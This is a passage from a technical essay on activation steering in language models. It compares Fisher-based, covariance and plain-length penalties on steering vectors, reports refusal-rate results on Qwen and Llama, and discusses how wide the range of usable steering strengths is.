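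For small pushes, the Fisher matrix F directly gives the resulting KL divergence. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) use a closely related matrix that measures how sharply the loss on a target token, such as the "I" that opens a refusal, curves as the steering vector changes. The main part of this matrix is an average of F over steered states. They remove the steering vector's components along the 15 directions with the greatest curvature.

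A control experiment on Qwen 2.5 7B compared the directions to which the model's predictions are most sensitive with the 15 directions along which its hidden states vary most. The average cosine similarity between the two sets was 0.077, about what random directions would give. A penalty based on variance can therefore miss most of these sensitive directions.

The subtraction removed only 1% to 5% of the mean difference's squared length, but it improved the steered text in all 25 comparisons across three behaviours and three models. Unsteered Qwen refused 78% of harmful requests. Adding a mean difference intended to increase refusal lowered the rate to 36–44%, while adding the corrected vector raised it to 88–98%.

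These comparisons overstate the benefit of the correction. The mean differences came from only 20 pairs of examples and often steered the model in the wrong direction. Azizi and colleagues also compared the vectors at equal strength rather than equal damage. On Llama, a strength of 3 caused a divergence of about 19 nats, nearly 200 times the budget of 0.1 discussed earlier. Weaker steering with the original vector would have avoided at least part of this damage.

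The evidence is strong enough to reject full weighting by within-group covariance as a general way to reduce divergence. The measured difference between COAST's matrix and plain length is too small to show whether COAST's matrix is better. To find out, someone would have to make the same push along the same d with plain-length, covariance and Fisher penalties, then compare the damage on tasks the user cares about.

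### Is the safe range wide enough to matter?

In the Eiffel Tower experiment, the useful relative strengths ran from about 0.33 to 0.67. The 23% gain in the worked example would raise the upper end only to 0.82. Cutting the damage to a quarter would double the original upper end to about 1.3, if the square law still held there. A guess of 0.67 could then be off by a factor of two in either direction and still be usable.

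Removing the sharp directions might achieve this, since it lowers the upper bound on the vector's curvature by a median factor of four. But the measured damage may not fall by the same factor, and nobody has compared the range of usable strengths before and after the correction. COAST's advantage over Slerp is far too small to suggest a range this wide.

A better direction may also make the best strength vary less between concepts, as it did for Xenos and colleagues on Llama. Their method uses covariance to filter the steering vector, favouring directions along which texts about the target concept vary and other texts don't. But this result doesn't show that a wider range of strengths works for each concept.

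So far, better penalties make the exact strength much less important only for prompts that shouldn't be steered, as AlphaSteer shows. For prompts that should be steered, the user still has to test a few strengths. Most of these methods also add another setting to choose.
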